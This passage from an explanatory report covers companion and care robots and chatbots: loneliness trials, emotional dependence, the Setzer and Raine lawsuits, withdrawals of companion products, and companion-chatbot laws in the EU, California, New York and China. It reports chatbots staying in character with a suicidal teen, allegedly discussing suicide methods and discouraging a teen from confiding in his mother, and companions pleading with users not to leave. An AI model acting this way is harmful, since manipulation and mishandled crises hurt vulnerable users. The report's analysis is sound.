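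Feedback looks more promising, judging by the experiments of Jones and colleagues. A care home can give staff feedback by recording what they find after each distress alert, which takes a few seconds, and showing them the running total. These records cannot reveal cases that both the robot and the staff missed, so someone would also have to check a sample of residents when the robot has not raised an alert.

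The system can hand a decision over to a person, but this uses the staff time that the system was supposed to save. In the distress example, 67 visits of ten minutes each take about 11 hours, eight of them spent on false alarms. If the robot checks each of a home's 40 residents five times a day, it makes 1,000 checks in five days, and the visits take staff a little over two hours a day.

The robot could ask residents whether they are all right before it calls anyone. Suppose, again for illustration, that based on their answers it cancels 39 of the 49 false alerts but also one of the 18 real ones. Staff would then make 27 visits, 17 of them (63%) to someone in distress. The visits would take four and a half hours instead of 11, but the number of people missed would rise from two to three. The third might well be a resident who says she is fine because she doesn't want to bother anyone, and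 a carer who knows her would look in anyway.

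## Companionship and emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is attachment to a social agent so strong that using the agent displaces other relationships or losing it causes distress. It can develop even with products not sold as companions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT.

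### Companionship, attachment and harmful dependence

Companionship means enjoying an agent's company. Georgeann Krell, 78, plays games and drinks coffee with ElliQ, and has talked to it about her husband's death. She told CBS News that ElliQ doesn't replace family and friends, and that "you have to make sure you know she's a machine."

Attachment is a bond with one particular agent. A man who would happily replace his robot with a new one that has an empty memory enjoys companionship but has little attachment to the robot. If he wants it repaired because its memory includes details about his wife, he is attached to it. Neither companionship nor attachment is a problem in itself.

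Three signs would suggest that dependence has become harmful:

- Displaced relationships: the person gives up human contact that they would otherwise have had and valued.
- Failed attempts to cut down: the person wants to use the agent less and can't.
- Distress at loss: the person suffers when the agent is unavailable, changed or withdrawn.

Distress is the weakest of these signs, because people also grieve for dogs and friends. A more worrying sign is that someone stops eating or sees nobody for weeks. Long hours alone are not a sign. A player who talks to a game's innkeeper every night may just enjoy it, but if he has missed his sister's birthday to do so and has twice deleted and reinstalled the game, he has a problem.

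Displacement is hard to establish for any one person, because it depends on a comparison that nobody can observe:

displaced contact = contact without the agent − contact with the agent

If a widow sees her friends less often after getting a robot, the cause may be the robot, or it may be that she has also stopped driving. Only a comparison between groups of people with and without robots can separate the two causes.

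### Trials of PARO

The largest trial of a companion robot took place in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared PARO, the robotic seal, with usual care and with a plush toy, which was a PARO with its robotic features switched off, among 415 residents with dementia. Residents spent 15 minutes with the seal or the toy on three afternoons a week for ten weeks, and no carer led the sessions.

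The researchers assigned whole homes to each condition at random, since residents of the same home might otherwise have shared a seal. This is called cluster randomisation, and it has a cost. Residents of one home have the same staff and routines, so their results tend to be alike and each adds less information. If n is the number of residents, m the number per home and ρ the correlation between residents of the same home, then

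effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With about 15 residents per home and a ρ of 0.05 (an illustrative figure), the 415 residents provide as much information as about 245 independent people. That is still a large sample for this field.

Video recordings showed that residents had more pleasure and less agitation with PARO than with usual care. PARO got residents to look and talk more than the soft toy did, but it was not measurably better at improving their mood or reducing their agitation. A standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference among the three groups. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold, which a care home can provide for far less than the several thousand dollars a PARO costs.

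The same team also fitted some residents with movement sensors. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a later meta-analysis, reports that step counts fell more in the PARO group, by day and at night. The drop at night could mean that residents were calmer, but they may also have got less exercise during the day.

Meta-analyses disagree about agitation. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents in care* found less agitation with PARO than in comparison groups, but no clear effect on depression or quality of life. *The Effectiveness of Social Robots for Older Adults* (Pu, Moyle and colleagues, 2019) found no statistically significant effect on agitation, anxiety or quality of life. Both meta-analyses included only a few small trials besides the one in Queensland.

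Averages may also hide differences between residents. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review, describes an analysis of a ten-week PARO programme in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and agitation benefited more. The analysis recommended reserving PARO for people with low to moderate agitation. This suggests that Edith, who has advanced dementia, is not the most promising candidate. But the review also describes group sessions led by trained nurses in which the quality of life of residents with severe dementia remained stable, so how staff use PARO may matter as much as the diagnosis.

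### New York's figure of 95%

New York has reported much better results with ElliQ. Officials told CBS News that among older adults who use the state's technology, loneliness and isolation had fallen by 95%, health and wellness had risen by 97% and quality of life had risen by 80%. These figures come from the state agency that hands out the robots. In 2023, the agency and ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, cited the 95% reduction as a reason to continue their partnership, according to ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), which also mentions unpublished data.

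It isn't clear what the reported 95% reduction in loneliness measures. Infobae's *Nueva York apuesta a robots con inteligencia artificial para combatir la soledad* (2026) reports that 94% of participants say they feel less lonely since they began using the robot, and calls the evaluation preliminary. The share of people who feel less lonely doesn't show how much their loneliness fell. If everyone's loneliness fell from 60 to 55 on a 100-point scale, 100% of users could truthfully say they felt less lonely, although loneliness had fallen by only about 8%. In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers' Quality Of* (2024), Intuition Robotics explained the 95% by saying that users engaged with ElliQ over 30 times a day and that three quarters of interactions related to improving well-being, but neither number measures loneliness.

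The number of participants is also uncertain. In August 2023, ICAA described a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers, but just over 300 had received a robot by the following month.

None of these accounts mentions a control group. Many people probably ask for a companion robot when they are loneliest, for example soon after a death, and some would feel better six months later even without one. People who dislike the robot may return it and miss the survey. Others may be reluctant to tell the agency that its gift made no difference.

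New York could run a randomized trial at little cost, because about 300 people are waiting for a robot. If the agency randomly chose who got one now and who got one in six months, it could compare two groups of 150 on a standard loneliness scale. A trial that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (2.8 × √(2/150) = 0.32). It would not take a robot away from anyone, since there are already too few for everyone on the list. In October 2026, researchers at UTMB, a medical university in Texas, were recruiting older adults to use ElliQ in a study (UTMB, 2026).

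### Relief after a chat and loneliness after two weeks

Randomised experiments with chatbots give conflicting results, partly because they measure loneliness at different times. In an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026), companion apps immediately relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did.

A two-week Canadian trial assigned 296 first-semester students to text an unfamiliar fellow student every day, chat with a chatbot named Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a student were less lonely at the end, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports. Chatting with Sam left students in a less negative mood than journaling did but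 had no lasting effect on loneliness.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with care when they were texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. If she is right, a more sympathetic chatbot would not help, but a robotic cat that seems to need stroking might, although the cat would not benefit from its owner's care.

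Kirk and colleagues tested whether warmth itself creates attachment. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Yet participants with relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were keener on future AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better.

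Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and a typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level. Developers might therefore reduce attachment by making an assistant a little less effusive. Making it much more effusive would probably put people off.

The paper compares this pattern to the early stages of addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. It classes 23% of participants that way, but that share means little by itself. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so if the two were unrelated, 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would be expected to show both. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. The pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who talked to a relationship-seeking version than among those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one, or one more person in every 23. This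 is a modest effect on people who talked to an assigned chatbot for a few minutes a day, and it is little evidence about those who choose a companion and talk to it for hours.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a smaller trial that gives reason for caution about claims that AI companions are addictive. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

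### Why heavy users are lonelier

In the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

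The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported some benefits of voice over text that faded with heavy use. The revised version, retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reported no significant effect of any condition. In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

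The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk, so this link did not come from the randomisation, though many reports have treated it as if it did. Cathy Mengying Fang, who led the study, warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

An invented example shows how misleading such a link can be. Suppose that 100 lonely people score 70 on a loneliness scale and 100 others score 30. Sixty of the lonely people and ten of the others become heavy users of a companion, which makes every one of them 5 points less lonely. The heavy users then average

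(60 × 65 + 10 × 25) / 70 = 59

and everyone else averages

(40 × 70 + 90 × 30) / 130 = 42

The heavy users are 17 points lonelier, even though the companion has helped every one of them. The link between heavy use and loneliness would look the same if the companion had no effect or did harm.

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can do better. If L is loneliness, U is use of the companion and t is the time of the survey, researchers can estimate

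Lₜ₊₁ = a × Lₜ + b × Uₜ

Uₜ₊₁ = c × Uₜ + d × Lₜ

A positive b means that heavier use predicts more loneliness later, given how lonely people already were. A positive d means that loneliness predicts heavier use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, increased use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more use, but use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. They call the analysis exploratory and are right to urge caution, because whether use predicts later loneliness depends on the measure.

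Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use reported less time with others in person and lower well-being. The link between use and well-being through in-person contact was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less contact, and the same increase in contact with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplied together, these give an indirect link of about −0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured contact only in the second survey, at the same time as use, so the data can't show whether heavier use reduced contact. A man whose friends have moved away might see fewer people and therefore talk to his companion more, which would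 produce the same numbers.

Even in a study that follows people over time, an event such as a divorce between two surveys can affect both loneliness and use. Randomly assigning the use itself solves this problem. Researchers could randomly offer isolated people a companion, a weekly phone call or nothing, or they could pay randomly chosen heavy users to stop for a month, as economists have done with Facebook. Paying people to stop using a companion they have had for a year raises an ethical problem, because it might cause the distress the study is meant to examine. Researchers would have to screen volunteers and let them go back at any time.

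### When there is nobody else

Suppose Rose is 91 and housebound, and has outlived her friends. She talks to a robot for four hours a day and would be miserable without it. She meets the definition of emotional dependence, but the robot has not replaced anyone in her life. One could compare it to a wheelchair, which people depend on without anyone thinking the dependence is bad for them.

The comparison with a wheelchair works only up to a point. A wheelchair doesn't change whether its owner wants to walk, but four hours a day with a companion that is always patient may make Rose less willing to put up with a neighbour who isn't. Also, when someone like Rose has no alternative, the reason is often a budget decision. A council that doesn't fund a weekly visitor has made a choice, even if Rose can do nothing about it.

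There is little evidence on how AI companions affect isolated people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. Companions may serve isolated people badly, or the unhappiest people may seek the most support. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else, though the sadness may have come more from the isolation than from the AI. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, told UBC News that students have plenty of chances to meet others, and that companions might help people who are more isolated, such as elderly adults. The New York widow whose robot called for help after her fall told Fortune that she wondered whether she could have got through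 her months of grief without it.

Dependence therefore doesn't seem bad in itself for Rose, though whether her comfort rests on a false belief is a separate question. Taking the robot away to make her independent would leave her with nothing. A better test is to offer her a visitor and let her keep the robot. If she enjoys the visits, she had an alternative. If she turns the visitor away, someone should ask why before blaming the robot, because she may just dislike the visitor. Her dependence is still dangerous because she has nobody to turn to if the robot fails in a crisis or the company withdraws it.

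### Missed crises and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court that October. According to her complaint, he had told a character about suicidal thoughts, and in their last exchange it stayed in character when he wrote about coming home to it. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, had agreed to settle, so no court has ruled on whether either company was at fault.

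The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a system can repeatedly urge a user to seek help and still continue a conversation it should have stopped.

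OpenAI acknowledged the same month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is a particular danger for dependent users, who tend to have the longest ones. The company estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week, and if ChatGPT mishandled only 1% of those cases, 12,000 people would be affected. The lawsuits cannot show what the real failure rate is, since they concern a few of the worst outcomes. (The next section covers laws that require crisis protocols.)

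### When a company withdraws a companion

In December 2024, Embodied told families that a funding round had collapsed and that their children's Moxie robots, which had cost about $800 each, would probably stop working within days. It offered no refunds but gave parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children. Cagiltay and colleagues studied the closure and found that its suddenness left families with an emotional and a technical burden.

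OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Users kept their conversations, and a newer model could read the same notes and imitate GPT-4o's manner, but some felt they were talking to a stranger. Users can also feel a loss when a company changes a companion without withdrawing it. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users mourned a partner whose personality seemed to have changed.

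Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 closures, restrictions and other changes to AI companion products and analysed posts on Reddit forums about those products. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. Several of these effects were larger when the change cut off more of what had sustained the relationship, or when the company did less to help users cope.

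The study probably overstates how much an ordinary update upsets people. Except when users lost access altogether, the researchers included only changes that had already drawn a documented negative reaction. Distressed users are also more likely to post, so the forums may have become gloomier without the average user feeling worse. But suicidal posts matter even if few people write them, and a company can expect some after it cuts off access.

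### What a provider might owe

A provider that withdraws a companion has a duty to do so carefully, whether or not the companion was a real friend. A doctor may stop treating a patient but has to give notice and leave time to find someone else, because the patient has come to depend on care that the doctor agreed to provide. A companion's provider is in a similar position. It invited people to form a bond, usually earned money from that bond, and can foresee that some users will suffer when the companion is withdrawn. It is also the only one that can keep the servers running. The provider does not have to run the product forever, but it must avoid the harm that it can prevent at reasonable cost.

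The easiest way to protect users when an AI companion is going to end is to tell them in advance. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that an AI interaction would end, and the most attached people benefited most. A few weeks' notice would give users time to say goodbye, save what they want and tell someone who can check on them. During that time, the companion should not plead with users to stay or sell them an upgrade to postpone the end.

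Users should also be able to export their conversations, the system's notes about them and the persona. The same persona can behave differently on another model, but users can still start again elsewhere or keep the export as a record. For a robot, continuity means that reminders and simple games still work without the company's servers, or that others are allowed to run the server software. Moxie's owners got such software only because volunteers wrote it.

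A bankrupt company can't pay for any of this, so it has to set the money aside while it is still selling robots. If a robot's servers cost, say, $5 a month, three months' notice would cost $15, or about 2% of the price of a Moxie. Parents are unlikely to negotiate such terms, but a public buyer could. New York could require Intuition Robotics to fund a notice period and deposit its server software with a third party before it places another robot with someone like Rose.

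Safety can justify withdrawing a companion faster. If it is encouraging users to harm themselves, three months' notice would prolong the harm, so the provider should stop the dangerous behaviour at once. The provider can still let people read their old conversations and direct them to human help. Notice reduces the harm of losing a companion but does not remove it. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 and gave them until late November, but some users still found the loss very distressing.

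### When the owner dies first

With older users, the relationship often ends because the user dies. Suppose Margaret dies, and her daughter asks the care home for everything the robot recorded. The notes include the evening when Margaret refused her pill and said, "Don't tell my daughter." They may also include remarks about other residents, who are still alive and never agreed to let the daughter see them.

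The law gives only partial guidance. The European Union's data protection regulation does not cover the dead, though member states may make their own rules. Most American states follow a model law that gives priority to the user's choice in the company's settings, then to a will, and then to the terms of service. Few people will have thought of their robot when making a will, so the company's standard terms may well apply.

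It would be better to ask Margaret when she moves in, and again from time to time, what should happen to the robot's notes. She might leave her daughter the photographs and the stories about her childhood, and have the rest deleted. Without instructions, the home could pass on messages that Margaret clearly meant for her family, keep the medicine records it is required to keep, and have the company delete the private conversations after a fixed period. It also has to make sure the robot's memory is empty before the next resident gets it, or the robot may talk to him about Margaret's daughter.

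## What laws, standards and product rules require

Laws on social agents must define acceptable behaviour in terms that a company can follow and a court can apply. Legislators have mostly required things that are easy to check, such as a notice every three hours. The rules that directly address manipulation and dependence are much vaguer.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Two of the bans concern social influence. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

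A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company wanted to distort behaviour, because the effect is enough. It is still arguable whether "purposefully" covers a manipulative technique that a model picked up in training. The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban more, though the Act gives no threshold for it. A companion's plea that keeps someone talking for another minute would hardly count, but the same plea every night for a year might, if the user lost his job through lack of sleep.

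Article 5 also bans software that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data such as faces and voices, so inferring sadness from typed messages falls outside the ban. A care-home robot that rated nurses' moods could break the law because the home is their workplace, but the ban probably doesn't protect residents. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) gives the comparable example of a phone line that analyses callers' moods, which is allowed if the company tells them. Emotion recognition outside the banned settings also counts as high-risk, but the resulting duties, such as risk management and human oversight, will apply only from December 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026.

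The Omnibus barely changed the main disclosure duty. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, only the machine-readable marking of generated content has a later deadline, and only for systems already on the market. Anyone who uses permitted emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it.

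The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 two weeks before it took effect. According to Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), they narrowly interpret the exception for cases where it is "obvious" that the user is dealing with an AI, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. Calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms of service is not enough. An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it acts. For example, an agent negotiating the sale of a sofa would have to tell the buyer that it is software acting for the seller. The guidelines aren't binding, but fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. The article does not require breaks or a crisis protocol.

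### California's companion chatbots

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Whether a system qualifies depends on what it can do, not on what the company sells it for. ChatGPT probably qualifies because it remembers past conversations. PARO and the robotic cats don't, because they have no language, although their owners may be just as attached to them.

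An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours of continued use, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. The break reminder isn't required for adults, however long they use the chatbot. An operator that never asks users their age may not know which of them are minors.

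The law exempts a game character only if its replies are limited to the game and it "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. A scripted merchant easily meets these conditions, but an LLM-driven pirate instructed to avoid these subjects may not, because players may still get it to discuss them, as they got Darth Vader to say slurs.

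The exemption could also discourage good behaviour. If the pirate character steps out of its role to ask whether a player is thinking of suicide, it has arguably discussed self-harm and no longer qualifies. A cautious studio might therefore prefer to block the subject and have the character talk about something else, even though losing the exemption would add little burden, since the law would then mainly require the referral the character was about to give.

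California's companion chatbot law also exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce output likely to elicit emotional responses. A speaker that sets timers is exempt, while the companion robot ElliQ almost certainly isn't. *California companion chatbot bill*, a guide by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, describes stand-alone voice devices as outside the law, which is true only of those that meet both conditions. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments exempted speakers and games and replaced outside audits with self-reporting. The bill lost some supporters because of these changes.

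### New York's AI companions

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and uses a different test. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing three things:

- remembering earlier interactions and the user's preferences
- asking unprompted questions about emotions
- keeping up a dialogue on personal matters

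The law applies only when all three conditions are met. A general assistant that remembers a user's divorce and discusses it every night, but never raises it first, therefore seems to fall outside the law. A company could also avoid the law by removing unprompted questions, the feature some users value most.

ElliQ appears to meet the definition if its questions about sleep or a sore back count as "emotion-based". Intuition Robotics would then be an operator with duties under the law. A New York state agency gives these robots away, so the state may be distributing a product that its law regulates. It is less clear whether the agency would also be an operator, because the definition of that term lists people, firms and business entities but not public bodies.

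Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell every user at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that the user is not communicating with a human. Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026) reproduces the rule, which doesn't require the opening notice more than once a day. The law doesn't define a continuing interaction, so someone who had 41 six-minute chats with a robot in a day might never reach the three-hour limit, despite talking to it for just over four hours.

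New York and California also enforce their laws differently. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* (2025). California's SB 243 lets someone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but it doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company fails each day for a year to remind a teenager to take a break, that could count as one violation or 365.

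New York's law imposes no special duties towards minors, though the state's legislators have considered a separate Senate bill, *Prohibition on unsafe AI companion features for minors*. In October 2025, US senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, as part of an inquiry that carried no penalty. The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine sued before either state's law took effect, so their cases are of little help in predicting how courts will interpret these laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority used an older law to fine the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly because its age checks were inadequate.

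### China's rules on human-like interaction

China's measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, regulate the user's relationship with the AI more extensively than the other rules do. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools unless these also provide such interaction. City-Yuwa (2026), a Japanese law firm, has translated all 32 articles.

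Providers may not cater to users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Providers must not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact or control users' psychology.

Some of the other articles are more concrete:

- *Leaving.* When a user asks to quit, including by voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. This comes close to banning the pleas and teasers with which companion apps answer a goodbye, if "I think I'll log off now" counts as asking to quit.
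- *Crises.* If a user is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The American state laws require only a referral.
- *Minors.* Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives. Other human-like services need a parent's consent for children under 14, and providers must try to identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode.
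- *Endings.* A provider that shuts down a service must announce it in advance if it can. The measures set no notice period, so a day might be enough. Users must be able to copy their chat records.

Every user must also get a reminder after each two hours of continuous use. (The table in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) attaches this reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but the translated article sets no such condition.)

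Providers have to give older people guidance on healthy use, display risks to them prominently and respond to their requests for help. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reported that a draft also banned services that simulate family members for older people. That would have ruled out a product like Hyodol, the Korean doll that talks like a grandchild. The final text drops the ban and encourages companionship services for older people.

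In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), an article in a Chinese social science journal, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue that the measures define key concepts poorly and identify vulnerable people too crudely. They propose taking mental condition into account. The criticism is fair, because the measures give special protection to a healthy 70-year-old but not to a severely depressed 30-year-old.

The fines are small. Even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), equal to two days of New York's maximum penalty. The power to suspend a service probably matters more, and app stores must also remove apps that break the rules. The measures allow adults to have virtual partners, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had all moved to withdraw features for building custom characters by the day the measures took effect. ByteDance's notice sent users to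 a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Some users who depended on their companions may therefore have lost them because of measures meant to prevent emotional dependence.

### What robot standards and medical-device law add

Safety standards for robots deal mainly with physical harm. ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, sets requirements against hazards such as collisions, falls and unexpected movement, so a robot could meet it and still constantly flatter its owner. The 2014 edition covers three types: mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. A humanoid that fetches water fits the first type, but the tabletop robot ElliQ and a robotic seal that sits on someone's lap fit none of them well.

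IEEE 7014, a voluntary standard published in 2024, sets out ethical practices for designing and using systems with "emulated empathy", meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate feelings. A company can ignore the standard unless a customer or regulator asks for it. A care home could write it into a contract, but would still have to test how the robot behaves in situations such as a resident crying.

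China has started to connect the two kinds of standard. The law firm analysis *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes a new national system of standards for humanoid robots as the physical counterpart to the rules on human-like interaction.

Whether a care robot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. In the European Union, qualifying purposes include diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease, and regulators judge the maker's intent from its labels, instructions and advertising. The United States applies a similar test. A robot sold "for company" is usually an ordinary consumer product, but if the maker advertises that it relieves agitation in dementia, the same robot may need clinical evidence and a regulator's clearance. PARO has been a medical device in the United States since 2009. A medication reminder alone normally doesn't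 make a robot a medical device, but software that recommends a dose probably would.

Makers have a reason to keep their claims modest, because a company can promise less loneliness without the evidence it would need to claim that its product treats depression, even if buyers take the two claims to mean much the same thing. Medical-device status also brings some AI systems under the AI Act's high-risk duties, which the Omnibus has postponed to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

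### Three cases

Suppose a care home gives Edith, who has advanced dementia, a talking version of PARO, the robotic seal. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the robot for a human, so the seal wouldn't need one. New York's daily notice would tell Edith that she isn't communicating with a human, which she already knows, but it wouldn't correct her belief that the seal is alive. The European notice would tell her that she is dealing with AI, which is closer to what she needs to know, but she may not understand it or may forget it the same day.

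In the second case, a widower buys a kitchen speaker for its timers. After a year he talks to it every evening about his wife, and it remembers what he says. In California the speaker may have lost its exemption by then, even though nobody decided to make it a companion. Its maker could find out by monitoring his conversations, but he might object to that more than to an unregulated speaker. New York's law would cover the speaker only if its maker had designed it for such a relationship and it asked about his feelings unprompted.

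The third case is a 15-year-old playing a pirate game whose first mate is run by an LLM and flirts with her. California's extra duties towards minors apply only if the company knows her age. China bans virtual partners for minors and requires companies to try to identify which users are minors. In the United States, the strictest rule that applies may come from a company rather than a law, since Epic forbids developers to create LLM-run romantic partners in *Fortnite*.

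The table assumes that each product is on sale in all four places.

| | Talking seal in a dementia ward | Speaker used as a confidant | Game companion for teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI notice; notice of any emotion recognition; ban on harmful exploitation of age or disability | AI notice, unless obvious; ban on harmful manipulation | AI notice, unless obvious; ban on harmful exploitation of age |
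| California | Crisis protocol | Crisis protocol, once it sustains a relationship | Exempt only if it cannot leave the game's subjects; otherwise crisis protocol, plus breaks for known minors |
| New York | Notices and crisis protocol, if it meets all three criteria | Probably nothing, unless it asks about feelings | Notices and crisis protocol, if it meets all three criteria |
| China | Emergency contact; guidance for older users; two-hour reminder | The same, once emotional interaction is continuing | No virtual partner or relative; restricted mode; parental consent under 14 |
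| Standards and medical-device law | Medical-device law, if sold as treatment; IEEE 7014 if adopted | IEEE 7014 if adopted | IEEE 7014 if adopted |
| What remains uncovered | Whether it may let Edith go on believing it is alive | Whether its advice serves him or its maker | Flattery and pressure that fall short of significant harm |

### Vague duties and notices that people ignore

Critics of these laws say companies can't comply with terms they can't interpret. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* asks whether repeated conversations with a customer service bot might count as a "sustained" relationship in California. China's ban on excessive catering is even harder to interpret, because a provider has to decide how much agreement is too much and whether it has damaged the user's friendships. Researchers struggle to establish displacement even with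 thousands of participants, as the previous section showed.

Law has always relied on vague terms like these, which is the usual defence of them. Nobody can list every act of negligence, so courts have given "reasonable care" its meaning case by case. Regulators can speed this up with guidance, as the European Commission did for Article 50. But guidance and case law take years, and until then vagueness can make companies overreact, as the withdrawals in China suggest. It also favours large companies, which can afford lawyers to argue about what the words mean.

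Legislators can avoid part of the problem by banning a specific behaviour. An inspector could repeat the goodbye test that De Freitas and colleagues ran and count how often an AI companion tries to stop her from leaving. China's rule on leaving could be tested this way. But a company could respond by moving the plea to stay to just before the user says goodbye, so specific rules need revising.

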